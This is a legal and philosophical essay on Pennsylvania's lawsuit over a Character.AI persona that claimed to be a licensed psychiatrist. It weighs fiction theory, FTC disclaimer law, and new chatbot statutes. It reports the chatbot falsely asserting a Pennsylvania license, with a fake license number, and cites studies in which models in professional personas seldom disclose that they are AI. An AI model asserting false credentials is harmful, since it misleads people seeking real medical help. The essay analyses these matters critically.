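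Pennsylvania courts make an exception when a statute forbids the conduct. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania Pub. Util. Comm'n v. Israel* (1947), in which the state's utility regulator sued people for running taxis in Philadelphia without the required certificates. The trial judge, Woodside, reasoned that the legislature's declaring conduct unlawful is "tantamount in law to calling it injurious to the public", and that continuing the conduct is irreparable injury. The Supreme Court affirmed the injunction based on his opinion. It applied the rule again in *Commonwealth v. Coward* (1980), and later summarized *Coward* as requiring a court to find only that the illegal activity occurred.

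In 1954 a county court read *Israel* more narrowly, noting that the utility regulator had sued under a statute that authorized injunctions. That reading would not hurt the Board, which also relies on such a statute.

The presumption covers only irreparable harm. The Board would still have to show a clear right to relief, so the arguments about "hold forth" and "practice" would come up at the start of the case. It would also have to show that an order would not do more harm than good. The company could point to the many users who enjoy its characters, but Woodside rejected the idea that breaking the law can benefit the public.

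The wording of the *Israel* injunction could also help the Board. It prohibited the defendants from operating the taxis and from "permitting or suffering" anyone else to operate the defendants' vehicles in the same way. A similar order against Character Technologies could cover what the company allows its characters to claim, which would fit the Board's allegation that the company broke the law by "allowing" Emilie to pose as a doctor.

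### Applying a 1985 law to a chatbot

The legislators who passed the Medical Practice Act in 1985 were thinking about human beings, and the company could argue that the Act should apply only to humans. Some other states have written laws specifically for machines. Since January 1, 2026, Oregon has forbidden any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, to use a professional nursing title, according to the law firm blog Health Law Advisor. Delaware has a broader law that also covers the title "doctor", according to Cooley. The company could argue that these states would not have needed new laws if older licensing laws already applied to chatbots.

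Delaware's legislators may only have wanted to remove doubt. A Delaware law from 2026 is also poor evidence of what Pennsylvania's legislature meant four decades earlier.

The wording of Pennsylvania's own statutes is less favorable to the company. Character Technologies is a legal person, even though a chatbot is not. Under the state's general definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, "person" includes a corporation unless the context clearly indicates otherwise, while "individual" means a natural person. The Medical Practice Act applies its prohibitions to any "person" other than a medical doctor, and only an individual can be a medical doctor. On a literal reading, a corporation can violate § 422.10 but can never qualify for the exception for medical doctors. The Act's penalties also apply to "the responsible officer or employee of any corporation", so the legislature had businesses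 in mind.

The company could reply that the injunction clause refers to stopping "him" until "he" has a license, which makes sense only for a human being. It could also ask for a narrow reading because violating the Act is a crime. Orlady addressed that kind of request in *Byrd*, writing that courts should construe penal laws strictly, but not so strictly that they defeat the legislature's obvious intention. Keeping unlicensed parties from claiming medical authority is close to the Act's central purpose. The Board's harder task is attributing Emilie's words to the company rather than to the user who created her.

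The argument from context is more promising. Read literally, § 422.10 would prohibit an unlicensed actor from announcing on stage that she is a licensed physician. No sensible court would read it that way, so "hold forth" must mean more than saying certain words.

The old cases offer some guidance on what that might be. Read, Byrd and Seibert put up signs or placed advertisements to attract patients, and in a passage quoted in *Read*, the state Supreme Court described the statute's purpose as limiting who may "invite public confidence" in their medical skill. The company can argue that a character on an entertainment site doesn't invite that kind of confidence. Emilie's listing partly supports this argument, since "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a game. Her answer about Pennsylvania is harder to reconcile with it, because the investigator asked about his home state and received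 a license number he could check against state records.

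## Statements made inside a role-play

A court that excuses a stage actor needs a reason that doesn't also excuse a fraudster who speaks the same words. The most influential philosophical account of the difference is Searle's (1975) *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*. It starts with earnest assertion, in which speakers commit themselves to the truth of what they say and to believing it, and should be able to give evidence for it. A newspaper reporter who fails any of these requirements has made a mistake, lied or written without grounds.

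A novelist who writes that a lieutenant pottered about a Dublin garden in 1916 does not take on a speaker's usual commitments, because, according to Searle, she is only pretending to assert it. Searle distinguished pretending to be Richard Nixon to get past the Secret Service, which is deception, from pretending to be him in a game of charades, which is not, and he thought fiction was the second kind of pretending. Its conventions suspend the speaker's usual commitments without changing what words mean, so "doctor" still means doctor in a play. Searle compared a playwright's script to a "recipe for pretense". An actor following the script says "I am a doctor" but only pretends to claim it.

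Searle offered no checklist, but on his account a false statement is innocent pretense only under certain conditions:

1. The speaker is performing and does not mean to deceive.
2. The audience shares the convention that suspends the speaker's commitments.
3. The convention covers that particular statement.

The last condition is necessary because most fiction contains some statements that its author asserts as true. Searle identified them by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle would be mistaken if he had Sherlock Holmes and Watson walk from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but not because Holmes never existed. Authors vouch for more of the real world in some genres than in others.

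The main alternative, from the philosopher Kendall Walton, gives the audience a larger part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that Walton regarded a work of fiction as a prop in a game of make-believe, like a tree stump that children treat as a bear. For Walton, a text is fiction because it has this function, which depends partly on the author's intentions and views about how people can properly use it.

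The two theories apply differently to chatbots. Searle held that nobody can pretend without intending to, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything. Walton's theory doesn't require such an intention, since even a tree stump can be a bear in a game of make-believe. It therefore fits Emilie more easily, but it depends more on how people use the site and less on what anyone meant by it.

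### Four human performances

A television doctor meets all the conditions. Viewers know they are watching a drama, and nobody would complain that the license on the office wall doesn't appear in the state's records. Mentioning real institutions makes no difference. In the first Sherlock Holmes novel, Dr. Watson has a medical degree from the University of London, and no reader has grounds to accuse Conan Doyle of inventing a credential. But the protection covers only the performance. If the actor wore the same white coat in a commercial and told viewers that, as a physician, he recommended a pill, he would be making a false claim.

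Medical schools hire actors to play patients so that students can practice interviewing them. A student asks about allergies, past illnesses and family, and the actor invents the answers or follows a script. These questions sound like sincere ones, so a realistic question doesn't by itself take a conversation out of a fiction. The exchange is fiction because the student and the actor have both agreed to the exercise. If the school sent the same actor unannounced to a working clinic, his answers would deceive the doctor. Pennsylvania's investigator was in much the same position as that unannounced patient, since he presumably wasn't depressed.

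An improviser is a harder case. Suppose she is playing a doctor and taking questions from the audience when a man stands up and asks whether she is really licensed. She can say yes if he is joining in, but if he is pale and clutching his chest, the same answer is a dangerous lie, because she can see that he no longer takes her answers as part of the act. Her innocent intentions at the start of the show don't excuse the lie. A responsible performer would drop the role and call an ambulance.

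Finally, suppose a man with no medical training rents an office, sees patients and prints at the bottom of his intake form that all consultations are for entertainment. He fails the first condition, because his business depends on patients missing or ignoring the notice. Invention alone doesn't make something fiction. The encyclopedia's example is "Jimmy's World", a largely made-up article that Janet Cooke published in the *Washington Post* in 1980 and that won a Pulitzer Prize. The usual view is that it was fraudulent non-fiction, because Cooke presented it as reporting, though one philosopher calls it fiction masquerading as fact.

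Character Technologies' position is closer to the improviser's than to that of the man with the intake form. The company puts its notice in the chat itself, and it would keep most of its business even if every user read and believed the notice, since people who chat with an anime villain don't need to think he is real. The dispute is about what happened when someone in a chat asked about a license.

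### The company's case: two characters talking

The petition itself contains much of the material for a defense. The investigator went to a site for talking to characters and picked one, Emilie, whose listing cast him as her patient. *Video Games as Self-Involving Interactive Fictions* (Robson and Meskin, 2012) calls fictions "self-involving" when they are in some sense about the people who consume them. *Still Self-Involved*, Robson and Meskin's later reply to a critic, defends the view that when a video game character does something with a sword, it is also fictionally true that the player does it. Emilie's listing similarly sets up a story in which whoever types is the patient. The company can argue that the investigator was playing that patient when he said he was sad, asked about medication and gave his home state.

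The character the investigator had made for himself also helps the company, because both people in the conversation may have been fictional. In its petition, the Pennsylvania Department of State attributes the symptoms and the home state to him rather than to the character. He verified the petition's facts, but he noted in his verification that the department's lawyers supplied the "language and style", and the petition never quotes his question about the license. If he was writing as his character, a fictional patient from Pennsylvania asked a fictional psychiatrist whether she could practice there, and the model continued the scene.

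*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026), a philosophy paper, gives this some support by arguing that people who talk to chatbots are engaging with fictional characters in Walton's sense. Unlike a novel, whose text is fixed, a chatbot responds to the user, so the two build the fictional world together, and users can bring in facts from their own lives. On that view, the "stint in Philadelphia" and the license look like details a cooperative scene partner would add after the investigator brought up Pennsylvania.

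Even the invalid license number is consistent with role-play. A careful scriptwriter would give a fictional doctor an unregistered number, because using a real doctor's would be a mistake.

This argument works well for most of what Emilie wrote. A user who knowingly chose to play her patient has little cause to complain that she kept calling herself a doctor or described a medical school in London.

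### The state's case: a question about the real world

The license question is different because it has an obvious use outside the story. A real person deciding whether to trust medical advice needs to know whether the doctor may practice in his state, while a fictional patient rarely does. The investigator asked after Emilie had told him that she could assess whether medication might help. Her reply named a real licensing system, the one that would protect him if she were a doctor, and included a license number. Green writes in *Assertion and Convention* that a person who asserts something commits to, among other things, being ready to give reasons when challenged. By giving a number, Emilie behaved like a speaker who was ready to support her claim.

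Emilie differs from Watson, whose degree the company can cite again, because Watson's readers can't ask him whether he is qualified to treat them. A novel's claims about its characters are addressed to all its readers, and none of them is offered an appointment. Emilie answered one person about his own state, in a conversation about treatment he presented as his own.

There was also no person playing Emilie who could have stepped out of the role. The improviser can see that a man is ill, but the model receives only text, and a person in distress may type exactly what a person enjoying a role-play would type.

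Models tend to stay in character, too. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models how they had acquired their expertise and what its limits were. With no assigned profession, they said they were AI in more than 99% of answers. When Diep told them they were professionals such as neurosurgeons or financial advisors, the rate fell to 36.2%.

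In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon alone, 22.7% of answers acknowledged being an AI. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4%, while telling it to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised the rate to 66.6%. Diep did not test Character.AI, and none of the questions asked outright whether the speaker was human or licensed, so Emilie might have dropped the role at a quite different rate. The experiment still undercuts any suggestion that staying in character was unavoidable, because it shows that instructions can make a model more likely to step out of a role, and Character Technologies writes some of the instructions for Emilie.

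The company might argue, more radically, that a language model can't assert anything and so can't falsely claim a license. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reviewed the arguments for this view, including that chatbots lack beliefs and intentions and have no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They concluded that chatbots are "proto-asserters", a little like a toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo". But if a model can't assert because it has no intentions, then on Searle's account it can't pretend to assert either, and the comparison with an actor fails. The argument would also excuse a chatbot on a real clinic's website that claimed a license it didn't have, though most people would attribute that claim to the clinic. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar theory, in which a machine speaks as a proxy for someone else, as a child does when her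 father sends her to buy flour. They object that it's often unclear whom a chatbot speaks for, and calling Emilie fictional doesn't settle whose words hers are.

The company gets little help from the view, held by several philosophers, that all conversation with chatbots is make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defended that view partly to explain how people learn true things from chatbots. He relied on a distinction between make-believe in which people care about the imagined things and make-believe in which they care about what they can learn about the world from the game. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) illustrates the first kind with a child who climbs on a couch and imagines that it is a fire truck. Mallory had the second kind in mind, and people engaged in it need not be conscious of pretending. Someone could treat Emilie as a doctor in this way, find out that medication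 might help and act on it. Emilie's answer about being licensed could therefore still affect what that person does, even if the conversation is called fiction.

Voinea and colleagues, whose theory helps the company in other respects, describe chatbots as "leaky" fiction. Books have chapter headings and video games have loading screens to mark the fiction, but a chat window looks like the ones people use to message their friends. Character.AI's notice is the kind of framing device they find missing elsewhere, and they cite an earlier version of it as evidence that companies stress the fiction. The notice establishes that the chat is a role-play, but it doesn't show that a particular user was still role-playing when he asked about Pennsylvania.

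### Whose understanding counts

Searle thought the author decides whether a text is fiction. That standard favors the company, because Emilie's unknown creator probably wanted a role-play and the company describes its whole site as entertainment. But the creator almost certainly never considered whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania, and so had no intention about whether Emilie's answer about it was fiction.

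A speaker's intentions are also a poor guide to whether the public needs protection. Green imagines a man rehearsing a gangster's lines from the musical *Guys and Dolls*. The man knows that an eavesdropper in the closet thinks he is speaking for himself, and out of spite he wants the eavesdropper to believe it. Green concludes that the man has still asserted nothing, because he conceals what he is doing. If that is right, people can mislead others without asserting anything, and a licensing law that covered only genuine assertions would miss some of the conduct it is meant to prevent.

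Walton's theory focuses instead on ordinary users. Voinea and colleagues think that most people can probably keep a chatbot's fictional world separate from their own lives, and they quote a woman who compared her chatbot partner to romance novels, which she reads knowing they aren't true. For users like her, Emilie's license and medical school are both part of the fiction. But Emilie's ordinary users may differ from those of Character.AI as a whole. People who search the site for "psychiatry" could include many who are curious or playing, and some who can't get an appointment with a psychiatrist.

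A user in real distress, like the sick man in the improviser's audience, might read "You are her patient" as a literal description of what was about to happen. Judge Orlady's concern for a "credulous public" in the old chiropractor case suggests that Pennsylvania law is partly meant to protect such users. But a rule based only on what the most trusting person believes would also threaten the television doctor, since a few viewers may believe in him too. The chatbot differs from the television doctor in that it can reply when a user asks whether it is licensed in Pennsylvania.

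## When the law lets a disclaimer undo a false claim

When Emilie claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license, the user's screen presumably also showed a notice to treat the claim as fiction. Consumer-protection law has dealt with similar combinations for decades, mostly in advertising. Under that law, a notice can change how the claims around it are judged, but only within limits. There is far less licensing law on disclaimers, and the closest precedent concerns software for preparing legal documents.

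### The overall impression of an advertisement

The FTC (1983) told a congressional committee that it treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The practice doesn't need to have actually misled anyone. A claim to be a licensed doctor would easily meet the second requirement, because the agency presumes that health claims matter to consumers.

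The FTC considers the impression that a whole advertisement leaves, disclaimer included, or, in the words of a court it quoted, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Under *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC staff's guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but "cannot cure a false claim". For example, a hotel that advertises free breakfast may add that the kitchen closes at ten, but not that breakfast costs $15. When a disclosure contradicts the claim, as the $15 price does, the staff advises changing the claim.

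In 2006 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a judgment against businesses that mailed people small checks with what looked like an invoice. Fine print on the back explained that anyone who cashed the check was signing up for a paid internet service. The fine print was accurate, but the mailing as a whole made the check look like payment of a small debt. The court held that the truthful disclosure didn't keep the mailing from being deceptive, and the businesses owed their customers more than $17 million.

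Another federal appeals court had accepted a disclaimer in 2002, in a dispute about weedkiller. The package had a picture of crabgrass, which shoppers might have taken as a promise to kill full-grown plants. A note said that the picture was for illustration only and that the product did not control mature plants. A competitor had won a preliminary injunction, but the appeals court set it aside. A picture can mean several things, and the note showed which meaning the company intended.

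The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania also left open the possibility that a disclaimer could correct a misleading claim, in a 1976 case about a lender that advertised loans with the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". The FTC had decided that no added wording could make the slogan honest, and the court reversed that part of the FTC's decision. A disclaimer is therefore more likely to work when the words it accompanies could also have an honest meaning.

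### Whether the notice qualifies or contradicts Emilie's answer

It is hard to tell whether the fiction disclaimer qualifies or contradicts the chatbot's statement "I actually am licensed in PA." If the whole chat was a role-play, the disclaimer qualifies everything in it, as the caption "dramatization" qualifies a whole scene in a television commercial, but if the question about the license was real, the disclaimer contradicts the answer. Both descriptions are fair, so the FTC's approach would be to ask what a reasonable user came away believing.

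Some of the FTC's principles would make that inquiry difficult for the company. When a business aims a practice at a particular group, the agency judges it from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. It gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. Character Technologies would describe its audience as people who enjoy role-play, but the state could point to the narrower group who search the site for "psychiatry", some of whom may be unwell.

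The FTC also holds a seller responsible for an advertisement that misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable people, even if most understand it correctly. Under this rule, the company couldn't win just by proving that most of Emilie's users were playing. It would have to argue that the others were unreasonable, like the few people in the agency's example who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

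A 1970s FTC case against a car dealer, Peacock Buick, is also awkward for the company. Buyers had signed contracts indicating that they didn't need credit life insurance to get financing, and the dealer argued that this ruled out deception. The FTC disagreed because salespeople had talked some customers into ignoring the disclosure. Emilie's reply could have a similar effect on a user who has read the notice but asks her directly to be sure, since she would tell him that she "actually" is licensed. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) expects regulators to examine disclaimers "contradicted by a bot's actual behavior."

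A seller that makes first contact through deception may also break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC now applies the overall-impression test to a customer's whole path through a website. On Character.AI, that path can begin with a search result that presents Emilie as a doctor. The company has said its notices appear in chats, which a user reaches only after choosing a character.

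The company's fiction disclaimer follows some of the 2013 guidance. FTC staff warned against relegating necessary disclosures to the terms of use and preferred designs that let people see them without scrolling. The disclaimer apparently does both, and its wording is plain, as the staff also recommended.

The disclaimer does less well on proximity to the claim. The staff wanted a disclosure to appear as near as possible to the claim that makes it necessary and to be repeated whenever the claim recurs. Where practical, they preferred to build the limitation into the claim itself. Under that approach, Emilie's answer would have said that she had no license. The company instead relies on one general sentence that is the same for every character.

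The FTC's letter discusses a contest advertisement whose headline might have misled people. The text below the headline corrected the impression, and its placement meant that nobody could enter the contest without reading it. Character.AI's users see the notice whenever they chat, but they can chat for hours without reading it. Under the staff guidance, the "ultimate test" is whether the information is actually conveyed to consumers, a factual question that can't be answered from the layout.

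None of this binds the Commonwealth Court. The FTC enforces a federal law against deception, but the Board has sued under a licensing law whose ban on holding forth as a doctor does not mention deception. In an FTC case, a notice that every reasonable user understood would defeat the charge because the claim would be unlikely to mislead anyone. Under the Medical Practice Act, such a notice would do so only if the court decided that holding forth also depends on the overall impression.

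That reading would be sensible, since it explains why an actor playing a doctor on stage breaks no law. But a court that borrowed the rule from consumer-protection law would probably borrow its limit too. Character.AI would then have to show that its disclaimer changed the meaning of Emilie's answer and did not merely contradict it.

### Parsons and the legal software

In the late 1990s, Parsons Technology sold *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program with more than 100 legal forms. It asked users questions and offered to prepare documents that suited their situation. The Texas committee that enforces the state's ban on practicing law without a license sued. In January 1999, federal judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling the program amounted to practicing law and barred the company from selling it in Texas.

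Fischer's *Policing the Self-Help Legal Market* recounts that the program's disclaimer told users that the company could not decide which forms were right for them and that they must use their own judgment and, if they thought it appropriate, consult a lawyer. The disclaimer was not on the packaging, and after the first use, people saw it again only if they opened the Help menu and selected "Disclaimer". The package label described the product as "developed and reviewed by expert attorneys". Sanders found that this kind of marketing created "an air of reliability" that made users more likely to be misled into relying on the documents.

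Texas law defined the practice of law by the service someone provides, including any that requires legal skill or knowledge, and not by whether customers were deceived. Sanders nevertheless considered how the marketing would affect users and how hard the disclaimer was to find, much as the FTC would have done. His approach helps Character Technologies because it suggests a court can consider a disclaimer in a licensing case. The outcome is less favorable to the company, although it could say its own notice is much easier to see.

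Sanders told Parsons to take any complaint about his ruling to the legislature, and software companies lobbied for a change. Lawmakers soon amended the definition of the practice of law, effective immediately, to exclude selling software that "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. In *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* (1999), the Fifth Circuit quoted the new text, threw out the injunction, and sent the case back without deciding whether Sanders had been right about the old law.

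The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) records the arguments Texas legislators heard about an earlier version of the bill. The bill's supporters trusted consumers to know that a computer program is not a real attorney. They pointed out that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal materials, and that six other states already had similar laws.

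Some opponents objected that the bill would let a product carry the required warning even if the rest of its packaging advertised it as a replacement for a lawyer. The enacted version required a more conspicuous warning, but the wording the Fifth Circuit quoted did not expressly forbid contradictory labels. As written, then, the Texas law gave a disclaimer more legal effect than the FTC does.

Other opponents worried about "cyber lawyers", interactive videos in which lawyers, or actors playing them, asked users about their problems and gave legal opinions. The opponents wanted such characters to meet the same licensing requirements as living attorneys. Texas passed the exemption despite that objection. A chatbot that plays a psychiatrist and offers an assessment is a close medical equivalent of a cyber lawyer.

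This is the best precedent for arguing that a clear notice can exempt a product from a licensing law. But the notice worked because the legislature changed the law, and Pennsylvania has not added a similar exception to the Medical Practice Act. A court there might leave such an exception to lawmakers, as Sanders did.

The Texas exemption also covered the practice of law but not false claims to be a lawyer. Supporters assured their colleagues that the state's criminal penalties for holding oneself out as an attorney would stay the same. Emilie's mention of depression and offer of an assessment resemble what the Texas software did, since they concern a service, but her claim to a license resembles the conduct those penalties cover. A Pennsylvania exemption modeled on the Texas one might therefore protect Character Technologies against the charge of practicing medicine, but not against the stronger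 charge of holding forth as authorized to practice.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

Parsons advertised a program that attorneys had reviewed. DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, the service charged $36 every two months at one point, and users typed their problems into a chatbot that was supposed to apply the law to them. One feature offered to help people sue for assault. It asked for a short phrase describing the incident and produced a half-page demand letter.

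The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's service did not operate like a human lawyer and that the company had never tested whether it did. The company had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

Under the final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim. The ABA Journal reported that the company settled without admitting liability. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

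DoNotPay used the word "robot" in its slogan, so its customers didn't need a notice that they were dealing with a machine. The FTC's complaint was about what the robot could do. Reminding users that a chatbot is not human is therefore a poor answer to a false claim about its abilities or qualifications. Character.AI's notice begins with such a reminder, but the company's defense depends more on the instruction that follows, to treat everything the character says as fiction. DoNotPay could hardly have given that instruction, because it sold legal help that people were supposed to use. Character Technologies sells entertainment, so its disclaimer is more plausible.

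The case also shows why an FTC settlement can't resolve a licensing dispute. The State Bar of California had separately accused DoNotPay of practicing law without a license and sent it a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023. The FTC's complaint describes that accusation but brings no charge based on it. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, stressed that he was not endorsing the bar's claim by voting for the case, because the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws.

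Ferguson also doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built an accurate legal tool or honestly advertised a less capable one. Character Technologies might cite the second case, since it openly describes its characters as fictional. But an invented license number is hard to describe as honest advertising of a limited service, whatever the company says about the site as a whole.

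### Laws written for chatbots

Since 2025, several states have passed laws on chatbots and health professions, and many of them target the claim itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, is close to what the Board wants Pennsylvania's older law to mean. California already prohibited people from using certain titles and phrases to imply they had a health care license. AB 489 makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its advertising or functions. Licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

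AB 489 also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. A notice that a character is not a real person could help a company under that rule. It would help much less under the rule on titles and licenses, which has no exception for systems with disclaimers.

Other states have focused on mental health. Dechert says Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have restricted AI from providing mental and behavioral health services. Nevada's AB 406 (2025) forbids a company to represent that its AI system can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist or similar provider. Violations carry penalties of up to $15,000 each. Tennessee's SB 1580 (2026) prohibits companies from advertising or representing that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional.

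The Illinois act, HB 1806, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and a company can't avoid this rule by offering therapy through AI. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A company in Illinois is therefore safer if it never claims to offer therapy than if it makes the claim and then disclaims it.

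These acts don't fully eliminate the fiction defense. The Nevada and Tennessee laws depend on what a company "represents", and Character Technologies could argue that a fictional doctor represents nothing about the real world. It can make the same argument about "hold forth" in Pennsylvania. By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) had added Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont to the list of states with bans, but Pennsylvania was not on it.

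New York's S7263A covers chatbots that do what only licensed professionals may do. Under the bill, operators "shall not waive or disclaim liability under this section" by telling consumers that they are interacting with a non-human system. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day. An earlier version would also have let individuals sue, but the Senate dropped that provision before passing the bill in May.

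There were no public reports of an Assembly vote by early December. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the year, so a bill that has not passed both houses by then must start again.

Even if it passed, S7263A might not rule out a defense like Character.AI's. Its sentence about disclaimers covers a notice that the chatbot is not human, but doesn't mention a notice that everything the chatbot says is fiction or that the character has no license. The company could also argue that its notice prevents a violation rather than disclaiming liability for one. A New York judge might well reject that argument as a way around the bill's obvious purpose. Still, the bill could have ruled out the fiction defense more clearly.

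The Texas and New York texts support opposite inferences about a law that doesn't mention disclaimers. Texas lawmakers added wording to make disclaimers effective, which suggests that disclaimers are no defense under a licensing law unless the legislature makes them one. But the New York senators' vote for wording that would make one kind of disclaimer ineffective suggests that it might otherwise have worked.

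The Medical Practice Act has neither kind of clause. The Texas inference is somewhat stronger, because Sanders had already ruled against a company with a disclaimer and the amendment responded to his decision. New York's senators may only have been trying to block an argument they expected companies to make. But neither legislature was interpreting Pennsylvania law, so I don't expect the Commonwealth Court to give either inference much weight.

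Congress also has proposals of both kinds. Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the CHATBOT Act, H.R. 7985, in March 2026. Alston & Bird reports that it would prohibit companies from implying that a chatbot holds a license in health care, law or several other professions. The FTC could enforce it, and affected individuals could sue.

*Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) describes a separate bipartisan proposal that would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell all users, at regular intervals, that they are not human and lack professional credentials. Character.AI's fiction disclaimer leaves out the point about credentials. Repeating the notice would also remind users later in a conversation, when they might be more likely to ask about a license.

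### Pennsylvania's own proposals

When Pennsylvania announced the lawsuit, it listed four measures Shapiro wanted the legislature to pass: age checks with parental consent, a duty to detect when children mention self-harm or violence, a ban on sexual or violent content featuring children, and a reminder that users are not talking to a human. As described in the announcement, the reminder would not have to mention licenses or professional advice.

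The company could cite this proposal to argue that the state itself regards notices as a remedy. That argument is weak because a government can require a warning and still prohibit the conduct that makes the warning necessary, as it does when it requires labels on medicines and punishes people who sell fake ones. The proposal is also poor evidence of what the legislature meant by "hold forth" in 1985, since at most it suggests that the governor thinks reminders do some good.

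The Pennsylvania House passed a chatbot safety bill 133 to 70 on September 28, 2026. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that it would require disclosures and other safeguards, with fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation. The attorney general would enforce the bill, which is mainly meant to protect minors. It went to the Senate, but the state's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, so the bill will have to start over unless the Senate acted before then.

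A House committee advanced two other bills on the day Shapiro announced the suit. Downard reports that one would require disclosure of AI-generated content, while the other would make health care providers disclose their use of AI and keep humans in charge of important clinical and insurance decisions. Only Democrats voted for the content-disclosure bill. The House had passed a similar proposal the previous year, but the Senate never gave it a hearing.

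These bills would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In Emilie's case, that would answer only part of what the investigator asked. A patient could know that Emilie was software and still believe the state had approved it to practice, especially after it gave him a license number.

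## Whether users notice and believe disclaimers

The company's defense assumes that a user who gets its warnings will not mistake a character's claimed license for a real one. This requires the user to see the warning, remember it when a character claims a license, believe it, and act differently because of it. Researchers have tested each step, but on other products and mostly with volunteers in short online surveys. None of the experiments below used Character.AI's warnings or a character that claimed a state license.

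### Seeing and remembering the notice

The best evidence on the first two steps is a July 2026 study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr). It had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat that said the content was AI-generated, and a banner that stayed on the screen. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

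Afterwards, 97.8% of the second group correctly recalled the label, so people can evidently notice a prominent label and remember it through a short chat. Character.AI's small fiction disclaimer is easier to overlook than a card and a banner.

The recall figure overstates how many people noticed the label, because 29.5% of people who were shown no label also remembered one. If Pennsylvania's case depended on what users recall, some users who testified that they had read a notice would be wrong.

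*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small student project, has a similar problem. In it, 52 volunteers gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had a disclaimer at the top, some had one at the end in small or bold type, and some had none. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.26 when it was at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Placement made no statistically significant difference, but the ratings are weak evidence about the influence of real disclaimers, since people also reported being influenced by ones that weren't there.

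These studies also provide little evidence about the effect of repetition. The British participants exchanged at most six rounds of messages with the chatbot, while a regular Character.AI user may see the same disclaimer for months. In a survey, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked vague warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred specific advice to verify results, but these preferences don't show which warnings people notice. According to the survey report, new users may need reminders more often. Pennsylvania's investigator had just opened his account, so he was probably more likely to notice the disclaimer than someone who had seen it every day.

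### Believing the notice

Most label experiments test only one point in Character.AI's notices, that the character is not a real person, and nearly everyone already believes that. In every group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of people said they had talked with an AI chatbot.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites a finding that some users take a chatbot for a human even when they are explicitly told it isn't one. A character with a name and a life story might fool more people than a chatbot that recites policy arguments. Still, users are more likely to know that Emilie is software but believe she is licensed than to mistake her for a human.

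*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a warning about the content itself. Its first experiment had 603 American participants in six groups. Some groups read a one-sided article, labeled as ChatGPT's work, in favor of cutting taxes for the rich. One of these groups then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another read a 174-word passage before the article, explaining why AI produces biased and false statements.

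The disclaimer did not significantly reduce trust in AI-generated information, although the data only weakly favored no effect. The longer passage did reduce trust slightly, explaining about 1.6% of the variation in it. An explanation therefore seems more convincing than a bare warning. Character.AI's notice is also a bare warning, but it goes further than ChatGPT's because "treat everything it says as fiction" implies that no claim should be taken as true. It is not known whether people take that literally.

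A warning can backfire by increasing trust. One volunteer in Todkar's very small study commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, and trusted it more as a result. A character who offers an assessment beneath a responsible-sounding notice could plausibly have the same effect.

### Acting on it

In the British experiment, the chatbot shifted people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label made practically no difference even though people remembered it. Quoting the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points (a small standardized effect of 0.25). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed because, unlike the instructions, it gave people no new information.

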